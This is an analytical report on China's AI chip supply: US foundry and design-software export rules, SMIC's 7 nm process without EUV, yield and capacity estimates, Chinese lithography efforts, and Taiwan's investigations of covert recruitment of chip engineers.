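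The chip must also pass the performance tests. For a die of 134 square millimetres, the test for performance per unit of area limits total processing performance to 1,600 units, or 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The limit is slightly higher for a 7 nm die because it can be larger. Huawei's Ascend 950, which uses dies from SMIC, reaches 8,000 units. Despite its older machines, SMIC can therefore provide a Chinese designer with about five times as much computing power per chip as TSMC may provide without a licence.

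The rule also treats equally fast chips differently depending on who designed them. Nvidia's H20 has 80 billion transistors but scores just under 2,400 units, and in January 2025 Nvidia could certify that the chip was below the limits. An identical chip from a Chinese designer would have failed the transistor test. T-Head's first Zhenwu chip reportedly matched the H20, so a foreign foundry would probably need a licence to make it now. This suggests T-Head relies on SMIC or on dies made before the rule, though the company has confirmed neither.

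Samsung has to follow the same rule. It could make a small inference chip for ByteDance if the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and Samsung packaged it in South Korea. Samsung could also include its own high-bandwidth memory, since the US controls on this memory don't cover memory packaged with a processor. That may be one reason ByteDance reportedly discussed manufacturing and memory with Samsung at the same time.

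ByteDance's reported partnership with Qualcomm may help it get its server processor manufactured. A large CPU can have more than 30 billion transistors and still perform far too few multiplications to count as an AI chip. If BIS accepts Qualcomm as the designer, Qualcomm can certify the chip's performance, and the transistor count does not matter.

BIS changed the rule twice in 2026. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan and other friendly countries that agree to report on their chips. They had until 13 April to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December. Applicants then keep their status for up to 180 days.

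The second change matters more to Chinese companies. The rule of 19 November, which also limits remote access to AI chips, restricts the ways to clear a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese designer without a licence had no other way to get a chip cleared. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean trade paper ETNews, reports that BIS sharply cut back the fast track for approved packaging companies to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. According to the article, Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies will probably suffer. Brooks (2026), in *US Chip Rules Put Samsung, TSMC China Shipments Under Scrutiny*, mentions reports that Samsung and TSMC had paused shipments to China, but this is weak evidence because the article appeared on a cryptocurrency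 news site.

### Five weeks without design software

A Chinese company probably designs its chips with American software, whichever foundry it chooses. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease restrictions on rare earth exports. Engineers could generally keep using the programs they had already installed, so they mainly lost updates and technical support. Five weeks is short compared with the two or three years it takes to develop a chip, but a longer ban would have been serious because foundries regularly revise the process data that the software needs. A narrower control from 2022, on software for the new type of transistor used at 2 nm, remained in force.

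Restrictions on particular customers also continued. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to selling design tools without a licence to a Chinese military university that had bought them under another name. It agreed to pay $140 million in penalties and forfeitures, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Huawei lost normal access to American design tools in 2019 and has invested heavily in Chinese replacements.

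### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is approximately:

*R* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. With *k* at 0.28, they can print lines 40 nm wide with gaps of 40 nm, or one line every 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with an *NA* of 0.33, the formula gives lines about 11 nm wide for the same *k*.

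A 7 nm process needs wires about every 40 nm, twice as dense as a DUV machine can print in one exposure. SMIC therefore has to build up the finest layers in several passes. There are two main methods:

- **Splitting the pattern.** Engineers put every second line on one mask and the rest on another. They print and etch the first set, coat the wafer again, and print the second set in the gaps. The two sets have to line up to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires may touch.
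- **Using the sides of a line.** Engineers print a set of temporary lines, cover their sides with a thin film and remove the lines themselves. Two strips of film remain for each original line. Repeating the process gives four. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so alignment matters less, but the method produces only long parallel lines, which engineers have to cut in further exposures.

The January 2025 rule also restricted parts and software that improve the alignment of existing DUV machines, because better alignment is so useful for this work.

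In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) counted more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. For a 5 nm process, they estimated that working without EUV would increase the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography makes up about 30 percent of the process cost, so the total would rise by about 17 percent, which they rounded to 20. This estimate excludes dies lost to additional defects. Every extra lithography pass requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and each step can leave a particle on the wafer. If 20 extra passes each ruined 0.5 percent of the dies, they would ruin almost 10 percent in total.

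SMIC has continued to improve its process. Patel and colleagues expected a chip from its next process, N+3, in 2025 or 2026, and Huawei's Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025. They thought N+3 could fit more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, but Epoch AI puts it at 113 million, about half the density of N3P. Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, probably because Huawei counts differently. A teardown reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) found higher density than before but much lower efficiency than in competing foreign chips.

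Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20 percent denser, and expects the company to remain at 5 nm or above until at least the end of the decade. Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54 percent more transistors in the same footprint.

This is much harder with an AI chip because its dies are larger. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If a company stacked untested dies in pairs, both dies would work in about half of the phone pairs, but in fewer than 2 percent of the larger pairs. Ascend chips are not due to use LogicFolding until 2030.

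### Good dies per wafer

Each computing die in the 910C measures 665 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of them. If yield is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is die area and *D* is defect density, about 41 dies (51 percent) work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and about 21 (26 percent) work at 0.2. Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer is enough for 20 chips in the first case and 10 in the second.

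For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced each computing die to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield as Huawei moved from TSMC's dies to SMIC's. The table compares the two chips:

| Defects per cm² | Good 910C dies, of 80 | 910Cs per wafer | Good 950 dies, of 143 | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 50 | 25 | 108 | 54 |
| 0.10 | 41 | 20 | 96 | 48 |
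| 0.14 | 32 | 16 | 82 | 41 |
| 0.20 | 21 | 10 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.24 | 16 | 8 | 55 | 27 |

At 0.2 defects, Huawei gets about three times as many 950s as 910Cs from each wafer. Each 950 contains 40 percent less computing silicon than a 910C, but the wafer still provides nearly twice as much working silicon. Packaging losses would reduce these numbers, while selling partly defective dies would raise them.

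SMIC does not publish its yields. The lowest well-known estimate comes from Reuters, which reported in late 2024 that only about 20 percent of 910Cs worked, while experts thought a viable business needed 70 percent. GZERO Media's *The US is thwarting Huawei's chip ambitions* cites both figures. A few months later the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 percent. If these yields refer to individual dies, they imply about 0.24 and 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If they refer to finished chips, some of the losses happened in packaging, and SMIC's defect rates were lower.

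In 2023, Chinese sources told Patel and colleagues that the defect density was 0.14 per square centimetre, about twice TSMC's rate for comparable processes. Epoch AI's assumption for phone chips in 2026 implies 0.26, but it is illustrative rather than measured. N+3 is also newer and more difficult than the process in the older estimates. The best available range is therefore 0.14 to 0.26, which means that 35 to 57 percent of the 950's dies work.

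### SMIC's capacity

SMIC does not publish its 7 nm capacity either. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that its first 7 nm plant would have 15 advanced DUV machines, each of which could expose about 165 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 60 exposures, the plant can finish:

15 × 165 × 720 hours ÷ 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers per month

This assumes that the machines never stop. CSIS later reported that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and the Financial Times reported that it planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. No reliable source has confirmed that SMIC reached either target.

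*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. SMIC's revenue rose again in the third quarter, to a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But we can infer little about AI accelerators from these results, because SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly strong demand to AI-related chips such as power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which foundries generally make on older processes.

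Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate obstacle for China than chip design, but Epoch AI argues that Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. The wafer figures support Epoch AI, at least for Huawei. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 31,000 wafers, or 2,600 a month. If Huawei also made 40 million phone processors a year, each of 137 square millimetres, those would take about 9,500 wafers a month.

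That totals about 12,000 wafers a month, well below 30,000. Either SMIC's real output is much lower than these estimates, or Huawei has enough wafers and lacks something else. The two accounts could both be true if SMIC supplies Huawei first and leaves the other designers short, but SMIC has not disclosed how it divides its capacity.

### The "dozens of factories"

Most of China's new fabs make older kinds of chip. Between 2020 and 2022, SMIC announced its four largest projects, plants in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin with a total cost of about $26 billion. All are for 28 nm and older processes, and together they are planned to make 340,000 wafers a month, roughly seven times SMIC's reported target for 7 nm. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, also makes mostly older chips and ran at 106 percent of its nominal capacity in late 2025, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions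 shake up global tech industry* (2026). DW also cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China has about 30 percent of the world market for older chips.

Hsiao (2026) concludes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that these foundries can fill their capacity, raise prices and make money, but have not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced processes.

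The number of fabs that could make AI accelerators is much smaller:

- **SMIC's advanced plants in Shanghai** are the main source of 7 nm chips.
- **Plants linked to Huawei** could add to this. In 2025 the Financial Times described a group of new sites in Shenzhen, including one for 7 nm chips. It later reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026, and that the three might together exceed SMIC's output at the time. Huawei disputed that it planned to open its own fabs. James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August 2026, so the new plants had probably not reached large-scale production.
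- **Memory fabs**, such as those of CXMT, could supply the high-bandwidth memory.

A plant for older chips may help SMIC make advanced ones, because much of the equipment is the same. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC had bought machines for "28nm" production and moved them to 7 nm lines. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments from South Korea to a customer on the US restricted list, according to Miller Chevalier. In 2023 Reuters had identified the customer as SMIC.

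### Chinese lithography and the EUV prototype

Chinese companies can replace some of this foreign equipment. Naura and AMEC make machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films, and Hwatsing makes machines that polish them. Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA, a leading American supplier, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). They have made much less progress in lithography, where they make about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, if the Chinese machines worked as fast as those in Patel and colleagues' estimate, it would take three years to build enough for one plant with a capacity of 30,000 wafers a month.

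*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of Chinese immersion DUV machines, which use water under the lens, had begun. Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their machines, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The best of these machines contains lenses that Germany's Zeiss sells only to ASML. If that is correct, its makers can't easily increase production until a Chinese company can make comparable lenses.

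A Chinese EUV machine is further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory earlier that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Reuters' sources said the Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Huawei was coordinating the companies and research institutes involved.

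The prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026, according to James. In October, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). Jo (2026) was sceptical of such statements in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

The light source is one of the hardest parts of an EUV machine to build. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a prototype from the start-up Langdao Silex that delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's recent machines use about 500 watts and expose more than 200 wafers an hour. If speed depended only on the power of the source, 15 watts would be enough for six or seven wafers an hour. The machine would also need mirrors polished to nearly atomic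 smoothness and a stage that positions each wafer to within about a nanometre. Epoch AI does not expect China to have production EUV machines until after 2030.

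## The recruitment of Taiwanese engineers

SMIC developed its 7 nm process under Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had spent about 17 years at TSMC and several more at Samsung. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, also grew up in Taiwan, and he started the company in 2000, just after TSMC had agreed to buy his previous one. TSMC sued in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them for trade secrets. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. In 2009 a California jury found against SMIC in a second case, and SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and gave TSMC some of its shares.

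### Liang Mong-song

Liang was born in 1952, earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined TSMC in 1992. He worked on each new generation of its manufacturing process and became a senior research director. TSMC passed him over for vice-president of research, and he left in February 2009. After some months at a Taiwanese university, he moved to South Korea. From October 2010 he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, which has close ties to Samsung, and taught at Samsung's in-house training institute. He formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after his non-compete agreement with TSMC had expired.

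Samsung was then struggling to move from 28 nm to 20 nm. Liang argued for going straight to 14 nm, and Samsung reached mass production about half a year before TSMC had a comparable process.

TSMC sued Liang in October 2011. Experts it commissioned compared several generations of chips under electron microscopes and found that Samsung's, which had once resembled IBM's, had become very similar to TSMC's. This suggests that Samsung had changed its approach, but it doesn't show that Liang passed on any documents. TSMC itself argued that he could save Samsung a lot of time and money without leaking any secrets, by advising it which direction to take.

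The court of first instance sided with Liang because his non-compete period had ended. TSMC won on appeal. The judges found that Sungkyunkwan had a special relationship with Samsung, and in August 2015 the Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. No Taiwanese court had previously kept a senior manager from joining a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired. But the case was a civil one, and by the time it ended Samsung was already making 14 nm chips.

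When Liang became SMIC's co-chief executive in October 2017, the company was still having trouble with 28 nm, which TSMC had introduced in 2011. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign because the board had brought in Chiang Shang-yi, his former boss at TSMC, as vice-chairman without consulting him. In a letter that Chinese media published, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in three years, from 28 nm to 7 nm, and that the 7 nm process was ready for trial production.

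SMIC persuaded him to stay. Its accounts for 2020 show that it paid him $1.53 million, more than four times as much as the year before, and gave him a home worth over 20 million yuan (about $3 million).

Later discoveries support what Liang wrote about 7 nm. In 2022 TechInsights found a 7 nm chip from SMIC in a cryptocurrency-mining machine, and in 2023 Huawei put one in a flagship phone. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called the phone chip "a milestone in China's semiconductor progression". The timing suggests that Liang made a difference, though he also had a large team and the foreign machines that SMIC had bought before the US restricted their sale. In 2026, at 74, he was still co-chief executive.

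Chiang, an American citizen, stayed at SMIC only briefly. The US government put the company on its restricted list three days after he joined, and he left in November 2021. He later told the Computer History Museum in California that joining SMIC was "one of the foolish things" he had done and that the Chinese government had not trusted him because of his Taiwanese and American citizenship, according to Asia Financial.

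### How many engineers moved, and for what pay

Neither Taiwan nor China publishes a count of the chip engineers who have moved between them. In the best-known estimate, the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly reported in 2019 that more than 3,000 had gone to mainland companies. Nikkei Asia compared this with the roughly 40,000 research and development engineers in Taiwan's chip industry, a ratio of about one in thirteen. The estimate covers memory companies and chip designers as well as foundries, but doesn't show how many engineers later returned.

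Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020 that two new Chinese chip makers, HSMC in Wuhan and QXIC in Jinan, had each hired more than 50 former TSMC engineers and managers. HSMC, which Chiang ran before he went to SMIC, offered TSMC staff two to two and a half times their total pay. heise's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years* also mentions bonuses and the prospect of promotion as attractions. HSMC ran out of money and closed in 2021 without mass-producing any chips, so even a precise count of recruits would be a poor measure of what China gained from them.

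*166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World, in which John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, said offers were often five times the Taiwanese salary and that he had heard of ten times. This is hearsay, and it may describe only a few senior people. The one recruit whose pay Rest of World documented, a 32-year-old chip designer, earned $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average in Taiwan.

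A large manufacturer can afford such salaries. A hundred engineers at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or 0.3 percent of SMIC's revenue in 2025.

### How a hidden office works

Many Chinese companies now hire Taiwanese engineers to work in Taiwan instead of asking them to move. They set up an office, usually in or near the chip-making city of Hsinchu, and conceal who owns it. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, wrote in 2026 that China uses indirect channels to recruit talent, steal technology and acquire controlled goods, according to The Decoder's *China actively targeting Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says* (2026).

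A headhunter, a staffing agency or a former colleague first approaches the engineer. In April 2021 Taiwan's labour ministry told staffing companies to remove advertisements for jobs in China, which gave recruiters another reason to offer jobs that appeared to be Taiwanese or American. The chip designer whom Rest of World interviewed joined Blue Ocean Smart System in 2020 believing it was American, and noticed only later that he had never spoken to an American colleague.

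The recruiter also needs a legal employer in Taiwan that doesn't look Chinese. Investigators and prosecutors have described several kinds of disguise:

| Company | Main business | Cover in Taiwan | Legal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | foundry | subsidiary of a company in Samoa | investigation announced in 2025 |
| Yunhe Zhiwang | networking chips | Singaporean company | investigation announced in 2025 |
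| Naura | chipmaking equipment | company run by a Taiwanese citizen | charges or deferred prosecution, 2025 |
| Canaan Creative | cryptocurrency-mining chips | company set up by a Taiwanese citizen | charges or deferred prosecution, 2025 |
| Blue X Micro | Bluetooth chips | branch of an American company | charges or deferred prosecution, 2025 |
| Gongjin Electronics | networking equipment | foreign company with a Japanese representative | raid in 2021 |
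| Xiaomi | smartphones | separate chip development business | two former executives convicted in 2024 |

The allegation against SMIC comes from the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau. In March 2025 the bureau gave few details beyond SMIC's alleged use of a Samoan company as cover and the office's location in Hsinchu county, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*. The claim about Yunhe Zhiwang, which also hired former Intel and Microsoft employees, appears in a summary by TrendForce. Prosecutors told Rest of World that Gongjin had first applied openly, but that Taiwan turned it down over alleged ties to the Chinese military.

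The parent company then has to disguise the money it sends to the office. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Naura moved 26 engineers to its front company by 2023 and funded the company through "agency fees". Canaan paid $15.42 million in "service fees", which covered salaries, research and other costs. Spread evenly over 2018 to 2024, that is about $2.2 million a year, enough to pay about 18 engineers $120,000 each or 37 engineers $60,000 each. Prosecutors alleged that Xiaomi's Beijing subsidiary covered the costs of a team of more than two dozen people.

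The engineers stay in Taiwan and send their work to China. Canaan's team uploaded data directly to servers in Beijing over encrypted virtual private networks. At Blue Ocean, the chip designer handed over code and designs in weekly video meetings with colleagues in Nanjing. He stayed because he liked the work. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and closed it, alleging that Blue Ocean was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed from its own by one character.

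This arrangement suits chip design because the product is code, which an engineer can write anywhere. It is much less useful for manufacturing, because an engineer who finds out why a production line ruins wafers needs access to the machines. SMIC can use a branch in Hsinchu to find and interview such engineers, but it still has to bring them to Shanghai or Beijing.

A hidden recruitment network in Taiwan is indirectly connected to Huawei's AI chips. In March 2021 investigators searched two Taiwanese companies, IC Link and WiseCore, that they believed belonged to Bitmain. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Bitmain was suspected of illegally recruiting hundreds of engineers over three years. According to SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion*, IC Link recruited local staff, while a Beijing company worked through WiseCore to place orders with TSMC and use Taiwanese expertise remotely. Sophgo,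 the Bitmain affiliate whose TSMC dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend chips, benefited from these arrangements. However, the 2021 investigation concerned recruitment and took place before Huawei obtained the wafers in 2024.

### When hiring becomes theft

Running an unapproved office is an offence even if the recruiter never asks for any documents. Stealing trade secrets is a separate offence, which an engineer can commit without having a job offer.

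The clearest cases involve payment for documents. Police in Taiwan arrested six current and former engineers of the German chemical company BASF. A Chinese supplier, Jiangyin Jianghua Microelectronics Materials, had allegedly bribed them for details of chemical processes used in chipmaking. In the alleged scheme, described in Winston & Strawn's *Taiwanese officials arrest six engineers over suspected theft of chemical solutions*, a retired senior employee helped the supplier poach four people from BASF's plant in Taoyuan and work with another who was still employed there. The supplier allegedly wanted to build a competing factory in China.

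Engineers may also take documents on their own initiative to impress an employer. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya for secretly filming confidential information, allegedly to get a well-paid job in China.

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager surnamed Chen. They allege that between May 2023 and February 2024, Chen and Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese national with a Hong Kong passport, planned a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials and recruit Taiwanese engineers. Chen allegedly copied 21 confidential TSMC documents to prove his expertise to Chinese investors and technical experts, according to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*.

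The case also involves an alleged link to the Chinese state, unlike most of the hidden-office cases. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) reports that investigators believe Ding took instructions from a political department of the Chinese military and reached Chen through an intermediary. Ding died before prosecutors could charge him. TSMC noticed irregularities in its internal systems and recovered all the documents before anyone could use them in China. Prosecutors have asked for seven years in prison.

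### What Taiwanese law forbids

The Cross-Strait Act, which governs Taiwan's relations with mainland China, requires Chinese companies to get approval before they invest or do business in Taiwan, even if they invest through a third country. Taiwan bars Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including design, and reviews proposals in others, as Lee reported for Reuters in March 2026. A Chinese chip design company therefore can't get permission to open a design office in Taiwan.

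Taiwan has raised the penalties several times. In 2019 the maximum fine for unauthorised investment went from NT$600,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000). In 2022 the legislature increased the penalties for operating without approval, extended them to people who lend their names to Chinese investors, and added economic espionage to the National Security Act. The main penalties are now:

| Law | Offence | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
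|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Strait Act | investing without approval | none | NT$25 million |
| Cross-Strait Act | doing business without approval | 3 years | NT$15 million |
| Trade Secrets Act | taking trade secrets for use abroad or in mainland China | 10 years | NT$50 million |
| National Security Act | taking core-technology secrets for China or another foreign power | 12 years | NT$100 million |

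Courts can exceed the maximum fine for stealing trade secrets if the offender gained more than that amount. The National Security Act applies only to technologies on an official list, which includes chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nm. An engineer who took a recipe for a 28 nm process to China could still face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act.

The government presented the 2022 provisions as a defence against Chinese poaching and theft, but prosecutors first used them in a case involving a Japanese company. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that in August 2025 they indicted three current and former TSMC employees over secrets from the company's 2 nm process. One of them, Chen Li-ming (not related to the deputy manager), had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. In April 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and four other people to up to six years, according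 to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*. The deputy manager's indictment three months later was the first under these provisions to involve an alleged transfer to China. Domino Theory's *Taiwan issues first national security indictment for TSMC leak to China* notes that courts had earlier given engineers convicted of spying for China much lighter sentences under the Trade Secrets Act.

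It is not in itself a crime for a Taiwanese engineer to take a job in China. A TSMC employee can resign and join SMIC in Shanghai. A non-compete agreement may delay the move, but Taiwanese labour law limits it to two years and requires the former employer to pay compensation of at least half the engineer's salary. Civil courts handle breaches of these agreements. The main exception is for people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding. They need permission to travel to China, even for a time after they leave the project.

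It is harder to decide what engineers may do with the knowledge in their heads. They may use general skill, such as a sense of which faults to look for first. But a specific recipe, such as the temperature and gas flow for one manufacturing step, can be a trade secret even if the engineer has only memorised it. A prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that someone had used it inside a Chinese fab.

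Engineers who work in a hidden office in Taiwan are in a less certain legal position. Taiwan restricts its residents from working for unapproved Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*. Prosecutors mainly pursue the people who run the office, but they also question the staff. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned by the Investigation Bureau, told Rest of World that some of them had trouble proving they could not have known who funded their employer.

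### The American rule of October 2022

US law goes further and restricts the work itself. Since 12 October 2022, a "US person" has needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at certain fabs in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, along with American companies and anyone in the United States. The rule applies to fabs that make any of the following:

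- logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer, or with transistors of the three-dimensional type used at those nodes
- DRAM, the main working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the spacing of its repeated features) of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 or more layers

Support includes delivering or servicing equipment, materials and software for such a fab, even if none of it is American, and authorising others to do so. The Commerce Department's BIS later explained that purely clerical work does not count, and in 2023 it exempted most Americans employed by companies from allied countries. It generally refuses licences for Chinese-owned fabs. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

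The rule affects Taiwanese recruitment because many of Taiwan's most experienced chip engineers studied or worked in the United States and became citizens or got green cards. They had to choose between their American status and working on advanced chips in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies in October 2022. Chiang would have faced the same choice if he had still been at SMIC. An engineer who lives in Shanghai and has only a Taiwanese passport is not a US person, so the rule doesn't prevent SMIC from hiring most of TSMC's workforce.

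### Investigations and convictions

The Investigation Bureau has searched suspected hidden offices in large coordinated operations. The four most recent were:

| Announced | Companies | Locations searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The latest operation ran from 13 July to 4 August and involved 330 agents, according to The Standard's *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026). The firms counted in such operations are suspects. When the bureau announced the August 2025 operation, for example, prosecutors had not yet charged anyone, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

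Over six years, the bureau completed 166 investigations of technology businesses suspected of hiding Chinese ties and 67 of China-linked trade-secret theft in the technology sector, according to previously unpublished totals it gave Rest of World. Rest of World found court records for 36 of the 166 cases. All 36 ended in convictions for doing business without approval, and 33 involved research and development or chip design.

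Taiwan's public database includes a case only after a judgment, so it leaves out trials still under way. The 36 convictions and 166 investigations therefore don't show that 22 percent of investigations lead to a conviction. Prosecutors also may not always win, even though all 36 cases ended in convictions.

Prosecutors prefer the charge of unapproved business because it is easier to prove. Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Rest of World that it is usually clear whether a company has its permits, whereas a trade-secret charge requires far more proof. About 70 percent of his office's illegal-operation cases lead to charges, compared with about 20 percent of its trade-secret cases. If those rates applied to the whole country, prosecutors would have brought charges in about 116 of the 166 illegal-operation cases and 13 of the 67 trade-secret cases. The convictions therefore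 show that Chinese companies concealed their offices, but not that the engineers who worked there stole anything.

Most of the companies that the authorities have named don't make AI accelerators. Those named in March 2026 included the storage-controller designer Yeestor, the analogue-chip designer SG Micro, the machine-vision company Aqrose, the electronics manufacturer Huaqin, and Anker, known for its phone chargers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Those named in August included the chip designers Goke Microelectronics and Shenzhen Torey, the battery maker CosMX, and Aosheng, which makes carbon-fibre materials. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that an operation in July 2023 covered Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of flash memory.

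SMIC is the only advanced foundry among these companies, which do not include Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. The absence of those three is weak evidence that they have no hidden offices, because the bureau usually names only some of the companies it investigates. But it means that no public Taiwanese case supports a claim that any of them recruited illegally on the island. Their absence is also consistent with Tobin's account in The New York Times, which attributed the foreign hiring to chip makers.

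### Why the numbers don't count departures

The number of investigations depends largely on how many investigators the bureau assigns. When it began its special operation in 2020, it assigned all 2,000. Rest of World's data suggest that the campaign peaked in 2021, with raids on 100 companies. The bureau has not released enough information to show whether violations also declined after that.

Even the figure for 2021 is uncertain. In April 2022 a senior official said the bureau was investigating about 100 companies and had raided another 27 or questioned their owners, and that seven had been prosecuted since the start of 2021, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Rest of World's 100 raids may therefore include companies that the bureau had only begun to investigate. New laws also affect the timing of raids. *Taiwan's MOJ raids 10 Chinese tech companies for local talent poaching* (Cheng and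 Grimes) notes that the authorities raided ten companies in 2022 immediately after the legislature increased the penalties.

Cases also differ greatly in size, though each counts as one. Naura's front company had 26 engineers, while investigators suspected Bitmain of recruiting hundreds. Prosecutors accuse the phone maker OnePlus of hiring more than 70 for an unapproved software operation that began in 2014, and they issued an arrest warrant for its chief executive, Pete Lau, according to Fortune's *Taiwan issues arrest warrant for OnePlus CEO* (2026).

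Most of the engineers in these cases never left Taiwan. A TSMC engineer who resigns and legally takes a job at SMIC's fab in Shanghai doesn't appear in the figures. The enforcement record therefore has more detail on chip designers in Hsinchu than on the manufacturing engineers SMIC needs most.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

Few of the companies have answered the allegations. SMIC did not immediately comment in March 2025, and Xiaomi has not responded publicly to the case against its former executives. OnePlus said its business was operating normally, which doesn't address whether it recruited without approval. The chip design company VeriSilicon denied wrongdoing after investigators raided its Taiwanese subsidiary in 2022. Its founder, Wayne Dai, told Chinese media that the office handled only sales and had never employed engineers or operated chip-testing equipment.

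Beijing rejects the whole campaign. In 2022, Ma Xiaoguang, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, called the raids politically motivated and accused Taiwan's ruling party of "smearing and intimidating ...".

Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, made a more substantial objection. She told Rest of World that Chinese companies had opened offices in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States because they needed products and markets, and that Western and Taiwanese chip companies also hire local staff in China. TSMC, for example, runs fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai. The comparison is fair for the hiring itself, but it doesn't explain why some Chinese companies disguised themselves as Samoan or Singaporean, although companies that can't legally open a design office have an obvious motive to do so.

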